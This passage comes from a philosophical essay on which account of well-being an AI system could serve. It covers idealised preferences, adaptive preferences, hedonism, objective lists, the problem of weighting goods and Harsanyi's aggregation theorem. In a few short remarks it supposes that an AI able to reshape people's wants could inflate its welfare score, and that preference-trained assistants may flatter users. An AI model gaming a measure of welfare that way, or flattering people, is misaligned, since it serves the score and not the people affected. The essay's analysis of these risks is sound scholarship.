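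The adviser's authority is harder to justify when the person doesn't already share the adviser's tastes. Zhuang imagines David, miserable in a foreign country, who thinks of turning on the radio and doesn't know there is a music festival nearby. If David already loves music, the adviser's recommendation to go has force, but that force depends on what he already wants. If only an informed David would love music, the actual David can ask why that preference should matter to him. And if observers can't tell what the informed David would choose unless they already know that music is good for him, the account is circular.

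In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), however, Sobel defends the general approach he had earlier criticised. He notes that someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still benefit from eating it. He would enjoy it with the palate he already has. David's case is similar if he would enjoy the festival as he is now. Rosati's objection applies only if David would have to become someone else to enjoy it.

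Loeb's objections are more practical. According to gwern's summary, he argues that learning enough would take lifetimes, and he worries that people's verdicts would keep changing as they learned more. Gwern answers that the limits of human psychology are not laws of physics, so a sufficiently powerful agent could exceed them. Anton Tupa, whose dissertation gwern also discusses, thinks an adviser could judge a life accurately from facts about it, without taking the viewpoint of the person living it. If he is right, the amnesia is unnecessary. But then the adviser never learns first-hand what she would have come to love, and those who think the value of some lives can be known only by living them will object that she is guessing.

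### A parliament of one person's selves

Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that a machine would use these procedures only to find out what is good for a person, not to define it. In their example, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the system simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. It appoints some of these versions to a parliament, where they vote on options and make trades. Muehlhauser and crazy88 add that sufficiently accurate simulations might themselves be moral agents to whom we have duties.

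They argue that this avoids three of Sobel's objections. Voting and trading combine the conflicting voices, and since no single self lives every life, nobody needs amnesia or has to recover from it. They leave open whether it also avoids the objection that the adviser might think the person would be better off dead.

The claim about amnesia is weaker than it seems, because if some lives can be judged only by living them, each member of the parliament is competent to judge only its own life. Muehlhauser and crazy88 acknowledge this, and say it might be fatal to a definition of the good but tolerable in an estimate. They also acknowledge that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, a parliament drawn at random might produce "a vote by the mad". Somebody therefore has to choose the members, which requires a view about which of her possible selves are fit to judge.

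The number of votes each self gets also matters. Suppose a woman of 20 is deciding whether to move abroad. Her extrapolated selves at 20 and 30 favour moving, while those at 40, 50 and 60 favour staying. Her life could develop in more ways from 20 than from 60, so a system that explores every path will simulate more versions of the younger selves.

| Starting age | Favours | Votes if each age gets one | Votes if each path gets one |
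|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Moving | 1 | 6 |
| 30 | Moving | 1 | 4 |
| 40 | Staying | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | Staying | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | Staying | 1 | 1 |
| **Result** | | **Staying wins 3–2** | **Moving wins 10–4** |

The two rules give opposite advice even though they use the same information about her. Trading votes would help somewhat. If the older selves care far more about savings than about where she lives, they might give up their vote on moving in return for a pension. But what a member of the parliament can get in a trade depends on how many votes it has. Weighting votes by strength of feeling would require a common scale for comparing the selves' feelings. The parliament therefore turns the conflict between the selves into a problem of how to weight their votes, without solving it.

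The philosopher David Enoch, to whom Sobel's 2009 article responds, raises a difficulty with the distinction between finding out and defining. He compares idealising a person's desires to making sure a watch has fresh batteries. Fresh batteries help because the time is independent of the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it two o'clock, replacing the batteries wouldn't make the reading any more correct. Enoch concludes that anyone who improves desires to get better answers is assuming that something other than desire makes those answers right.

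Sobel disagrees. Researchers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best may let her cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order, and run the test blind, with no expected answer in mind. These precautions ensure that her preference responds to what the ice cream is like, but her preference still makes one flavour her favourite.

A machine that uses a parliament as evidence needs an account of what the votes are evidence of. If they are evidence of the person's pleasure, or her share of certain objective goods, the machine should check them against whatever else it knows about those things. If they are evidence of what she would want under perfect conditions, as Sobel's account suggests, the parliament approximates an ideal judgement, and the objections from 1994 apply to that judgement. Gwern says that Sobel's argument needs the premise that the ideal judge never errs, and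 that this premise would rule out every serious moral theory. For example, an agent might have to decide whether a computer program will ever halt, knowing that a bomb depends on it, and no method can answer all such questions. This is a good defence of a procedure that sometimes makes mistakes, but it doesn't help if, as Rosati suspects, the perfect judge has no settled preference, because then there is no correct answer.

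### Preferences that depend on the life a person leads

Some conflicts would remain even if every self were well informed. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. A bachelor has the opposite problem, because he will wish he were single if he marries and married if he doesn't.

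If the bachelor knew that he wouldn't like being married, he might see no point in it, which would solve his problem. Bykvist agrees that information solves the problem when someone wants a thing only on condition that he will still want it when he has it. But ideals don't depend on that condition. For example, a person who wants to be honest in twenty years wants this even if he will no longer care about honesty then. Since people with different lives may hold different ideals, nothing guarantees that their informed preferences will agree.

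Bykvist then shows that two natural principles can contradict each other. One is that a life is good for a person if she would favour it while leading it. The other is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. He represents attitudes by numbers, positive for favouring and negative for disfavouring. Put into the career example, one of his cases looks like this:

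| | Attitude to the Oxford life | Attitude to the Swedish life |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives in Sweden | 8 | 6 |

She prefers Oxford in both rows, so the second principle implies that Oxford is better for her. But if she lived in Oxford, she would be indifferent to her life, and if she lived in Sweden, she would favour it. The first principle therefore implies that her life in Sweden would be good for her and her life in Oxford wouldn't, so Oxford can't be better.

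Bykvist resolves the conflict by comparing only the attitudes she would have to each life while leading it. That means comparing 0 with 6, so Sweden is better. Her Swedish dreams of Oxford don't count, because how she would feel about a life she isn't leading is irrelevant to how good that life would be for her. He rejects a penalty for regret, since her attitude to her Swedish life as a whole should already include any regret she feels in it.

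His solution works only if the numbers mean the same thing in both rows. If the fiddler's 6 is on a different scale from the philosopher's 0, we can't use them to judge which life is better. Here zero at least means indifference, but comparing 6 with 4 would also require a common unit.

Bykvist assumes that each person's attitudes stay constant throughout life, but utilities are also hard to compare when a person's attitudes change. Suppose a man of 25 can spend his money or save it. Spending is worth 10 to him at 25 and 0 at 60, while saving is worth 4 at 25 and 5 at 60. Spending has the higher total, 10 to 9. If we double the unit for the older man, which his preferences alone give us no reason not to do, saving has the higher total, 14 to 10. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard, who defends the nineteenth-century view that comparing utilities is as much a problem within one life as between different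 people.

The problem may be easier to solve within one life. The man at 60 can remember being 25, and much of his body and temperament is the same. But he remembers his youth with the concerns of a 60-year-old, as Sobel's ideal self remembers the village, and the 25-year-old can't remember being 60. Neither age has an obvious right to decide. The older man knows more, but he may have lost ideals that the younger man was right to hold, and his preference isn't better informed just because it came last.

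### Wants that have shrunk to fit

People who live in poor conditions for a long time often stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the result *adaptive preferences*. Suppose a widow in a poor village wants only a dry roof, enough rice and visits from her son, and has all three. A lawyer in the capital wants ten things and has eight. A system that scored people by the share of their wants that were satisfied would give the widow 100% and the lawyer 80%, and it would help the lawyer first.

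Sidgwick was concerned that some conduct changes people's desires so that they come to want a lesser good more than a greater one. He considered it worse still if a man never recovers and lives until death "the life of a contented pig". His definition addresses this by appealing to what the man would desire *now* if he foresaw the consequences. A young man who foresees such a future can reject it. But the definition gives less protection to someone whose desires have already changed in this way, because it starts from his present desires.

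Information may still help the widow. If she stopped wanting treatment for her bad hip because she thought none existed, learning of an operation could restore the desire. Vividly imagining things she has never known, like the untasted pineapple, might also lead her to want them. The case is harder if deprivation has changed what she is able to value. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations which full information removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". An adviser without the widow's limitations might want her to have a very different life, and she could answer, as in Rosati's argument, that this adviser isn't her.

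If a system instead ignored every want that had adapted to bad circumstances, it could discount wants that are a person's own. A man who loses the use of his legs and takes up chess may come to love it as much as anyone, and that love is no less his own because an accident led him to it. A monk may want very little because he has thought carefully about what is worth wanting. To tell these men from the widow, the system would need to know how their wants formed, and would probably also need a view of what a decent life contains, which would come from an objective list.

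Bykvist's proposal is especially vulnerable to adaptation because it judges a life by how the person feels while leading it, so a life that trains someone to love it scores well. In his comment, Yudkowsky says that if he were a heroin addict he would think heroin an excellent idea, and that this is no reason to give him any. Bykvist can reply that his numbers represent only rational, autonomous and authentic attitudes. That would presumably exclude the addict's enthusiasm, but someone still has to decide whether it excludes the widow's contentment. If her contentment counts, a machine able to reshape people's wants could easily raise its score.

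### More than one ideal self

Idealising a person from a single starting moment may still produce several acceptable selves. Shemmer imagines a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. As a believer, he wants his actual self to convert too, while another informed and equally rational version remains an unbeliever and has no such wish.

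Full information can add options as well as rule them out. A woman loses her wish to be a famous athlete once she knows how bored and anxious she would be. But she also learns about careers, places and friendships she has never considered, and she could build a life she would endorse around many of them. A version of her who became a trauma surgeon and one who became a hill farmer may each understand the facts and still find the other's life baffling. If there is no further standpoint from which to judge between them, her present values and full information together don't determine what is best for her.

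One response is to let the actual person decide which of her possible selves to trust. This respects her freedom, but it returns the decision to the less informed person whose judgement we were trying to improve. Shemmer suggests instead that the adviser give only advice that could in principle be justified to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. The convert couldn't then impose his faith, since the facts don't require it. But Shemmer argues that the resulting account of well-being conflicts with our ordinary judgements about what is good for people.

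A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, torekp, accepts the indeterminacy. A good theory of welfare might leave some lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness doesn't settle whether some people are bald. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. This seems reasonable for advice to one person, because the system can tell her that both lives are good and leave the choice to her.

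A person's ideal selves, the versions of her with full information and better reasoning, may disagree about how much something benefits her. When other people's interests are at stake, she can't resolve that disagreement by choosing for herself. Suppose a system could give a grant to her or to a stranger. Even on a common scale, her ideal selves might value her gain at anything from 4 to 9, while all of the stranger's ideal selves value his at 6. Whether the grant would do more good for her than for him then depends on which of her ideal selves the system consults.

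## Pleasure and objective lists as the measure

The woman's ideal selves put her gain from the grant anywhere between 4 and 9 because they want different things. Hedonism and objective-list theories each offer a measure of welfare that doesn't depend on what anyone wants, which would avoid this dispute.

### The experience machine

Hedonism counts only pleasure and pain, but "pain" here has a broader meaning than in everyday speech. In *AI Wellbeing*, an article on whether AI systems could have welfare of their own, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note that most hedonists count nausea, depression and itching as pain.

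The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank, wired to electrodes, while it seemed to you that you were making a friend or writing a great novel. Many people judge that this life would be much worse for them than an ordinary one, though more pleasant. If they are right, welfare depends on something besides experience.

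Hedonists can reply that refusing the machine shows what people want, which may differ from what is good for them. The father with the insurance policy wanted the life that was worse for him, and a woman might refuse the machine because her children need her to be there. But many people think the machine would be bad for them even if nobody depended on them.

Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, tested whether people prefer the life they already have. He asked participants to imagine that they had been living in Nozick's experience machine and could now leave it. About half chose to stay when told nothing about their real lives, and most did when told that they were in reality inmates of a maximum-security prison. Attachment to a familiar life therefore probably explains part of the resistance to the machine. It can't explain all of it, since the other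 half in the first case were willing to give up a familiar life for an unknown one, apparently because the unknown one was real.

### Comparing pleasures

Hedonism seems to make it easier to compare welfare between people. Human brains have much the same parts, so if pleasure is a state of the brain, one person's pleasure is the same kind of thing as another's. We might then compare pleasures as we compare blood pressures. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument for measuring pleasure.

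Someone would have to calibrate a brain scanner that measured pleasure. Suppose it reads 40 for two diners, but one rates her meal 6 out of 10 and the other rates his 8. He may have enjoyed his meal more in a way the scanner misses, or they may have felt the same and used the rating scale differently. More readings from the same scanner won't show which is true. We have to assume that similar brain states go with similar feelings. That assumption is reasonable for two healthy adults, but less safe for people whose brains differ through age, illness or long use of painkillers.

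The promise also depends on what pleasure is. Some philosophers think experiences vary in pleasantness as sounds vary in loudness, a quantity an instrument might measure. But the warmth of a hot bath, the taste of chocolate cake and the challenge of a crossword have no obvious feeling in common. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, most philosophers of well-being therefore prefer *attitudinal* theories, which explain a pleasant experience by the person's attitude to it. On the desire-based versions, an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it. The amount of pleasure would then presumably depend on how strongly she wants it, so comparing two people's pleasures would mean comparing the strengths of their desires, which hedonism was supposed to avoid.

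Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also retell Fred Feldman's example of Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet and no sensory pleasure. He gets that, enjoys it, and dies happy. A hedonist who counts only sensations has to score Stoicus's life near zero. A hedonist who also counts his enjoyment of the quiet can score it much higher, but that measure is even less like a physical measurement such as blood pressure.

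Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger (2006) suggest a cruder measure, the *U-index*, which avoids comparing intensities. It is the share of time during which a person's strongest feeling is a negative one, so each person only has to compare her own feelings with one another. But a night watchman who is mildly bored for 4 of his 16 waking hours scores 25%, while a woman who has one hour of agonising headache scores about 6%. The index ranks him as worse off because it doesn't measure how bad the headache is.

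### What goes on a list

Objective-list theorists think that more than one kind of thing makes a life go well. Parfit suggests a list with knowledge, being morally good, using one's reason, developing one's abilities, having children and raising them well, and being aware of what is truly beautiful. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, John Finnis (1980) lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples. The lists overlap a good deal, but Finnis's includes religion, so a monk and an atheist would score differently on it even though they might score the same on Rice's.

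The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum measure *capabilities*, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be. Sen points out that a fasting man and a starving man may eat equally little, but the fasting man could eat if he chose. Nussbaum names ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with others; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Sen has declined to fix a list and wants public discussion to settle what belongs on it.

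None of these lists explains why its items are good. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) distinguishes *enumerative* theories, which specify what is good for people, from *explanatory* theories, which specify what makes it good. For example, the Ten Commandments list wrong acts, while the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them gives the reason without listing any. A desire theory is also explanatory, since it implies that whatever you want is good for you because you want it.

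On this classification, hedonism is an objective list with one item. Fletcher describes an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If he feels some anyway, a hedonist has to count it as good for him, although he does not want it. Anyone who rejects objective lists for ignoring people's attitudes should therefore reject hedonism too.

Critics ask why a list should contain these goods and not others. Fletcher answers that every theory eventually reaches a claim it can't explain, such as the hedonist's claim that pleasure is good or the desire theorist's claim that getting what you want is good. He also suggests testing a list by imagining two people who have the same amounts of every good on it, then giving one of them something extra, such as knowledge. If she seems better off, that is some evidence that knowledge belongs on the list. But she may seem better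 off only because she has achieved something by learning, in which case listing both achievement and knowledge would count the same benefit twice. Fletcher's own list is achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose a woman plays the violin superbly because her parents made her practise. She is fully informed, has thought about it for years, and doesn't care whether she ever plays again. Parfit's list includes the development of one's abilities, so her playing seems to make her life go better. Railton calls a conception of someone's good "intolerably alienated" if it might fail to engage that person.

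Fletcher thinks this objection defeats some lists but not his, because every good on his list consists partly of a favourable attitude. Nobody can be a friend without affection, or achieve something without having aimed at it. The violinist who never aimed to play well has achieved nothing in his sense, so his theory doesn't count her playing as a benefit.

This deals with complete indifference, but not with someone who has the attitude and disapproves of it. The ascetic enjoys his wine and wishes he didn't, and a hermit may feel affection for an old friend while believing, after full reflection, that such ties are a distraction. On Fletcher's list, the pleasure and the friendship are still good for them. That may be correct, since people can be wrong about what they need, but it means something can be good for a person who rejects it on reflection.

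The paternalism worry is that a system using an objective list will force the listed goods on people. Fletcher replies that a list only specifies what is good for someone, not whether anyone may "foist" it on her, and that a desire theorist also needs a separate account of when interference is permissible. This is right about the theory, but a machine that maximises the score would still need an independent rule about consent, even if autonomy were on the list. If forcing a man to give up smoking raises his health by 5 and lowers his autonomy by 2, the total still rises by 3.

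A system that promotes capabilities can leave people more choice, because it can ensure that a man is able to eat well and still let him fast. Nussbaum makes an exception for children, who need to actually attend school to have real choices as adults.

### Requiring both value and endorsement

Parfit suggests combining the two kinds of theory into a *hybrid* view, on which something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and she also wants or enjoys it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) mentions a person who neglects his health and relationships to devote his life to counting the blades of grass in a field. A desire theorist who looks only at how much he wants this has to call his life a success. On the hybrid view, he gains nothing from the counting because it isn't worthwhile. A violinist who doesn't care about her playing gains nothing from it either.

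A looser hybrid counts a thing as good if it is *either* worthwhile *or* something the person cares about in the right way.

| | Worthwhile | Endorsed | Good if both are required | Good if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting grass | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The violinist's playing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A treasured friendship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The strict version respects people's attitudes, but it has trouble with adaptive preferences. If the widow in the poor village no longer wants her hip mended, mending it does her no good until she wants it again. One could ask whether she *would* endorse the operation if she understood it, but then the adviser with full information has to speak for her again. The looser version counts the mended hip as a benefit at once, but it has to count the grass as one too.

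### The weights

Designers who agree on every item must still decide how much each one matters. For example, they have to weigh health against friendship to judge whether Grace, who scores 8 out of 10 on health and 2 on friendship, is better off than Hamid, who scores 4 and 7.

| Weight on health | Weight on friendship | Grace | Hamid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

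Grace is better off under the first pair of weights and Hamid under the second. They tie when health has a weight of 5/9, or about 0.56, so two people who otherwise agree will disagree about whom to help if one gives health slightly more weight than that and the other slightly less.

The weights also mean nothing until we fix the scales. If we score friendship out of 20, Grace's 2 becomes 4 and Hamid's 7 becomes 14. With the weights still at 0.7 and 0.3, her total is now 6.8 and his is 7.0, although neither life has changed.

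Fletcher leaves the weights open. Finnis argues that his seven goods are equally basic and can't be ranked on a common measure, so on his view no pair of weights is correct. This is a serious gap when a system must choose between Grace and Hamid. It would be less troubling if the list only guided Grace in running her own life, since she could decide for herself what to put first.

One cautious response is to rank two people only when one of them leads on every item. Someone with 9 and 8 is better off than both Grace and Hamid whatever the weights, but the rule doesn't rank Grace and Hamid. The longer the list, the fewer pairs the rule can rank. If scores on different items were independent and never tied, one of two people picked at random would lead on every item half the time with a two-item list, once in 32 times with Fletcher's six items, and once in 512 with Nussbaum's ten. Real scores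 tend to rise and fall together, so one person would lead on every item more often than this, but the rule would still leave most hard cases undecided.

It can also contradict people's own views of their lives. Suppose Grace weighs health at 0.3 and friendship at 0.7, while Hamid does the reverse. Each could be in one of two situations, described by a pair of scores with health first.

| Better situation | Worse situation | Reason |
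|---|---|---|
| Grace with 3 and 6 | Grace with 8 and 2 | Grace prefers it (5.1 against 3.8) |
| Grace with 8 and 2 | Hamid with 7 and 1 | Grace leads on both items |
| Hamid with 7 and 1 | Hamid with 4 and 7 | Hamid prefers it (5.2 against 4.9) |
| Hamid with 4 and 7 | Grace with 3 and 6 | Hamid leads on both items |

Each ranking looks reasonable, but together they form a cycle. So a system that lets people weigh the goods in their own lives can't always rank someone who has more of every good as better off.

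### Fleurbaey's equivalence approach

The economist Marc Fleurbaey avoids the circularity by relying on each person's own trade-offs and comparing people only in a *reference situation*, commonly full health. The system asks each person what income, combined with full health, she would consider exactly as good as her current life, and then compares those incomes.

Suppose Carla earns 40,000 a year, Dan earns 30,000, and both have the same chronic back pain. Carla would give up 15,000 a year to be rid of it, so her equivalent income is 25,000. Dan would give up only 2,000, so his is 28,000. Carla therefore counts as worse off despite earning more, because the pain matters more to her. The method uses only the trade-offs each person would accept and doesn't compare how strongly they feel.

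But the answer depends on the reference. If we take life with back pain as the reference, neither of them has to give up anything to reach it, so their equivalent incomes are 40,000 and 30,000, and Carla is now better off. An argument for using full health is that when two people are both well, it seems fair to call the richer one better off without asking about their attitudes to illness. The designer has to make that judgement about fairness.

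In this approach, the designer chooses which goods to consider and each person supplies the trade-offs between them. If those trade-offs must reflect full information, a person's ideal selves may again disagree. One of Carla's ideal selves might give up 15,000 to be free of pain, and another only 8,000. People also can't always say how much income a good is worth to them. Hamid may have no idea what income would make up for losing his friends, and may find the question insulting.

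### Whether idealised people would agree on a list

If everyone with full information and sound reasoning wanted the same goods, an AI system would help people in much the same ways whether it used an objective list or idealised preferences.

Gabriel gives some reason to expect agreement about the items on an objective list. He thinks most people accept that well-being has certain core elements, and he reports that measures based on capabilities have gained some acceptance across cultures. But he also cites Hume's view that a person can be fully informed and skilled at choosing means while having any goal, including a harmful one. A man who met both conditions could still want to count grass.

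Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, doubt that views of the good life reliably converge. They contrast Buddhist traditions, in which flourishing means freedom from craving, with Confucian traditions, which stress harmony and obligations to others, and existentialist ones, which stress making one's own life. Followers of all three might put friendship on a list of goods, but they would probably weight the goods differently and so disagree about whether a daughter should give up her career to care for her father.

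One could guarantee that idealised preferences match the objective list by building the list into the definition of "rational". Gabriel attributes views of this kind to Kant, Parfit and Sen, who hold in different ways that reason also requires us to choose worthwhile ends. The grass counter would then not be rational, and his idealised self would want health and friends instead. But the designer would have to know which ends are worthwhile before working out what that idealised self would want. The list would already contain this information, so deleting the simulated preferences would change nothing. The preferences might still affect the measure if reason settled only which goods matter and left each person to weigh them. Gabriel sets this conception of rationality aside because people dispute it and its defenders disagree about which ends it requires.

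### Objective interests in AI design

Gabriel considers several things an AI system could follow, from a person's literal instructions to her idealised preferences, and sees many advantages in following her objective interests, which he takes to include health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He argues that disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow and that researchers can gather evidence about what makes lives go well. A system that served people's interests wouldn't help them harm themselves, and if it responded to the interests of everyone in a group, it would be less likely to harm others.

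He nevertheless treats interests as a limit on what a system may do, and prefers to guide it by moral principles. Stealing may be in someone's interest, and blaming an innocent man may be in a society's interest if it prevents a riot, but both would be wrong. His claim that disagreement is narrow also holds better for which items belong on the list than for how much weight each should get. Most people would agree that Grace needs friends and Hamid needs a doctor, but that doesn't settle which of them a system should help.

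For an assistant that serves one person, a practical argument for lists is that her wishes can mislead it. It sees what she clicks on and asks for, which often reflects what she wants at that moment, and its maker may profit from supplying exactly that. A list gives the assistant something else to aim at, but it then has to rely on measurable proxies for the goods on the list, and these can be poor. For example, Gerlach and colleagues (2017) found that illness explained only about 20% of the variation in reported well-being among people towards the end of life. The assistant must also resolve conflicts between items on the list, such as when a user's plans would make her happy this year but damage her health in ten years.

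Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They argue that training on people's preferences can work against flourishing, because users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. They decline to choose among pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and the exercise of human excellences, because they think these support one another. They suggest measuring, among other things, whether an assistant helps a user finish a task while also building the skills to do it alone next time.

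To avoid paternalism, they want users and communities to set the goals themselves. A user could choose a system that simply follows instructions, or authorise one that holds her to her long-term aims when she is tempted to drop them. This resembles the strict hybrid, since the system promotes worthwhile things that the user has endorsed. They distinguish their proposal from CEV because they don't assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint.

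A system can avoid choosing a theory of welfare when the theories favour the same action. They conflict when a student enjoys having the system write his essays and wants it to continue, but is learning nothing. His pleasure and present wishes favour continuing, while an objective list that includes knowledge favours stopping. If he has already asked the system to make him a better writer, it can follow that instruction. Otherwise, it needs weights for the theories or a rule about whose view prevails.

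User-set goals also don't determine who should get a scarce thing that two users both want. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that AI systems may by default serve the preferences that are easiest to read or have the most money behind them, and they call for fairness between rich and poor. Gabriel likewise says that a system based on interests would need a way to handle trade-offs between people's claims.

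## Why the utilities of different people cannot simply be added

Suppose a system has to choose one of four options, A to D, that affect only Ana and Ben. It knows their idealised preferences, including their preferences between gambles, and represents them with the utilities in the first two rows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **11** | **10** | **0** |
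| Ana, with her numbers doubled | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total after doubling** | **20** | **12** | **10** | **0** |

B has the highest total, 11 against 10 for A. If we double Ana's numbers, A wins by 20 to 12, although Ana would still make the same choices. Multiplying her numbers by anything above 10/9, or about 1.11, is enough to put A ahead of B.

The numbers come from a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They assumed that a person can rank any two gambles, that her rankings never form a cycle, and that small enough changes in the odds never reverse a strict preference. They also assumed *independence*, which means that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after we mix both with the same third gamble in the same proportions. Anyone who meets these conditions ranks gambles by *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of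 the outcomes' utilities. Ana's 1 for B means that she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of D. Her numbers would still represent that indifference if we doubled them all.

Her choices between gambles therefore show that the step from D to A matters ten times as much to her as the step from D to B, but not how either step compares with one of Ben's. Asking her about more gambles would measure the ratio more precisely, but it wouldn't allow a comparison with Ben. Giving her full information wouldn't either, because her ideal self's utilities also have an arbitrary unit.

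Ana's zero point is just as arbitrary. Moving it doesn't change which option has the highest total, but it can change the result under a rule that favours the worst-off person. In the original table, the lower of the two utilities is 0 under A and 1 under B, so this rule picks B. If we subtract 20 from each of Ana's numbers, she becomes the worse-off person under every option, with −10 under A and −19 under B, and the rule picks A.

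### Robbins and the case of Nero

Economists once compared people's utilities freely. *Marginal utility* is the extra benefit a person gets from one more unit of something, and the marginal utility of money falls as a person's income rises. Many economists concluded that an extra pound benefits a rich man less than a poor one, and that progressive taxes therefore raise total utility. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* calls this the favourite demonstration of the "old welfare economics".

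Lionel Robbins attacked the argument in the 1930s because it draws a conclusion about two men from a premise that only compares each man with himself at a different income. Suppose a transfer raises the poor man's utility by 8 on his scale and lowers the rich man's by 1 on his. The total rises by 7, but if we multiply the rich man's numbers by ten, it falls by 2. Pivato (2010) reports in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that Robbins held comparisons between people to be "purely normative" and without "scientific content", though he thought normative analysis had an important role in economics. On this view, an economist could recommend the tax, but not as a finding of economic science.

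Others went further and called comparisons between people meaningless, which is hard to believe. Sen asked whether Nero's gain when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Pivato imagines Zara, who is healthy and safe along with her family and friends, and Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp with his family and friends. Zara is better off on any account of welfare. Greaves and Lederman describe a man who gives $5 to buy a mosquito net because he believes a child will gain far more from it than he will lose.

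Pivato also argues that we can't avoid such comparisons when a decision changes someone's preferences. A depressed patient may want to harm herself before treatment but not afterwards. Her doctor can't simply defer to her preferences, because the treatment changes them. He has to compare how well she would fare as each of the two people she might be.

These cases count against the claim that comparisons are meaningless. They are consistent with Robbins's narrower claim, because we judge that Zara is better off partly by assuming that safety and torture affect her much as they affect Juan, and nobody's choices show that this assumption is true. The cases are also easy because the differences are so large, so they don't help us decide whether Ana's unit is worth 1.0 or 1.2 of Ben's, which would determine whether the system should pick B or A.

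### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi argued that a weighted sum is the right form for a social welfare function, whatever the weights turn out to be. His aggregation theorem has three premises, given here in a slightly strengthened modern form:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
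- The social preferences, which a planner or machine would use to choose on everyone's behalf, also satisfy them.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too. If someone prefers the first gamble and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first. This is a *Pareto* condition.

It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. For Ana and Ben,

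*W* = *a* × (Ana's utility) + *b* × (Ben's utility) + constant,

where *a* and *b* are positive.

The four options in the table are enough to see why. Set society's utility for D at 0, and call its utility for A 10*a* and its utility for C 10*b*. So far these are only labels for however much society values A and C. To find what B must be worth, compare two gambles:

- Gamble 1 gives a 50% chance of B and a 50% chance of D.
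- Gamble 2 gives a 5% chance of A, a 50% chance of C and a 45% chance of D.

Ana's expected utility is 0.5 for both gambles, because 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10. Ben's is 5 for both. Since both people are indifferent, society must be too. Society's expected utility is half of *W*(B) for gamble 1, and 0.05 × 10*a* + 0.5 × 10*b* for gamble 2. Setting these equal gives *W*(B) = *a* + 10*b*, which is *a* times Ana's utility for B plus *b* times Ben's. The general proof applies the same reasoning to every option. The weights are positive because Ana prefers A to D while Ben is indifferent, so society must prefer A to D. Likewise, society must prefer C to D because Ben does and Ana is indifferent.

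The theorem rules out many other formulas, such as multiplying the utilities together, but it does not determine the weights. A is worth 10*a* and B is worth *a* + 10*b*, so A is better when *a* is more than 10/9 of *b*. B is therefore better with equal weights, but A is better if Ana's weight is 2 and the other weight is 1. Doubling Ana's weight has the same effect as doubling her numbers, so choosing the weights is the same decision as choosing the units.

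In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism. One can always rescale people's utilities so that every weight is 1, but that means choosing the units to fit an existing social ranking. Some later versions of the theorem add an axiom of *anonymity*, roughly that the ranking shouldn't depend on who gets which utility. This axiom yields equal weights, but it is fair only if a utility of 10 means the same for Ana as for Ben.

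Critics have also questioned the premises. Peter Diamond (1967) doubted that social preferences should satisfy the axioms. Suppose society has one dose of a medicine and considers giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben equally good. The axioms then imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to Ana, although the toss seems fairer because it gives Ben a chance.

The Pareto condition troubles people who value equality. Suppose one coin toss gives two people either 10 units of utility each or 0 each, and another gives 10 to one of them and 0 to the other. Each person expects 5 from either toss, so the condition requires society to be indifferent between them, even though the second always ends in inequality. Greaves reports that Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont also object to the condition, because people are authorities on their own tastes but not on the facts, so society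 needn't defer to preferences based on false beliefs. This second objection has less force against a system that uses idealised preferences, because full information would remove the false beliefs.

One can reject the axioms of expected utility and still keep the utilitarian approach. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* presents a related result that assumes none of these axioms, so it allows some goods to be incomparable or infinitely more valuable than others.

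### Whether these utilities measure welfare
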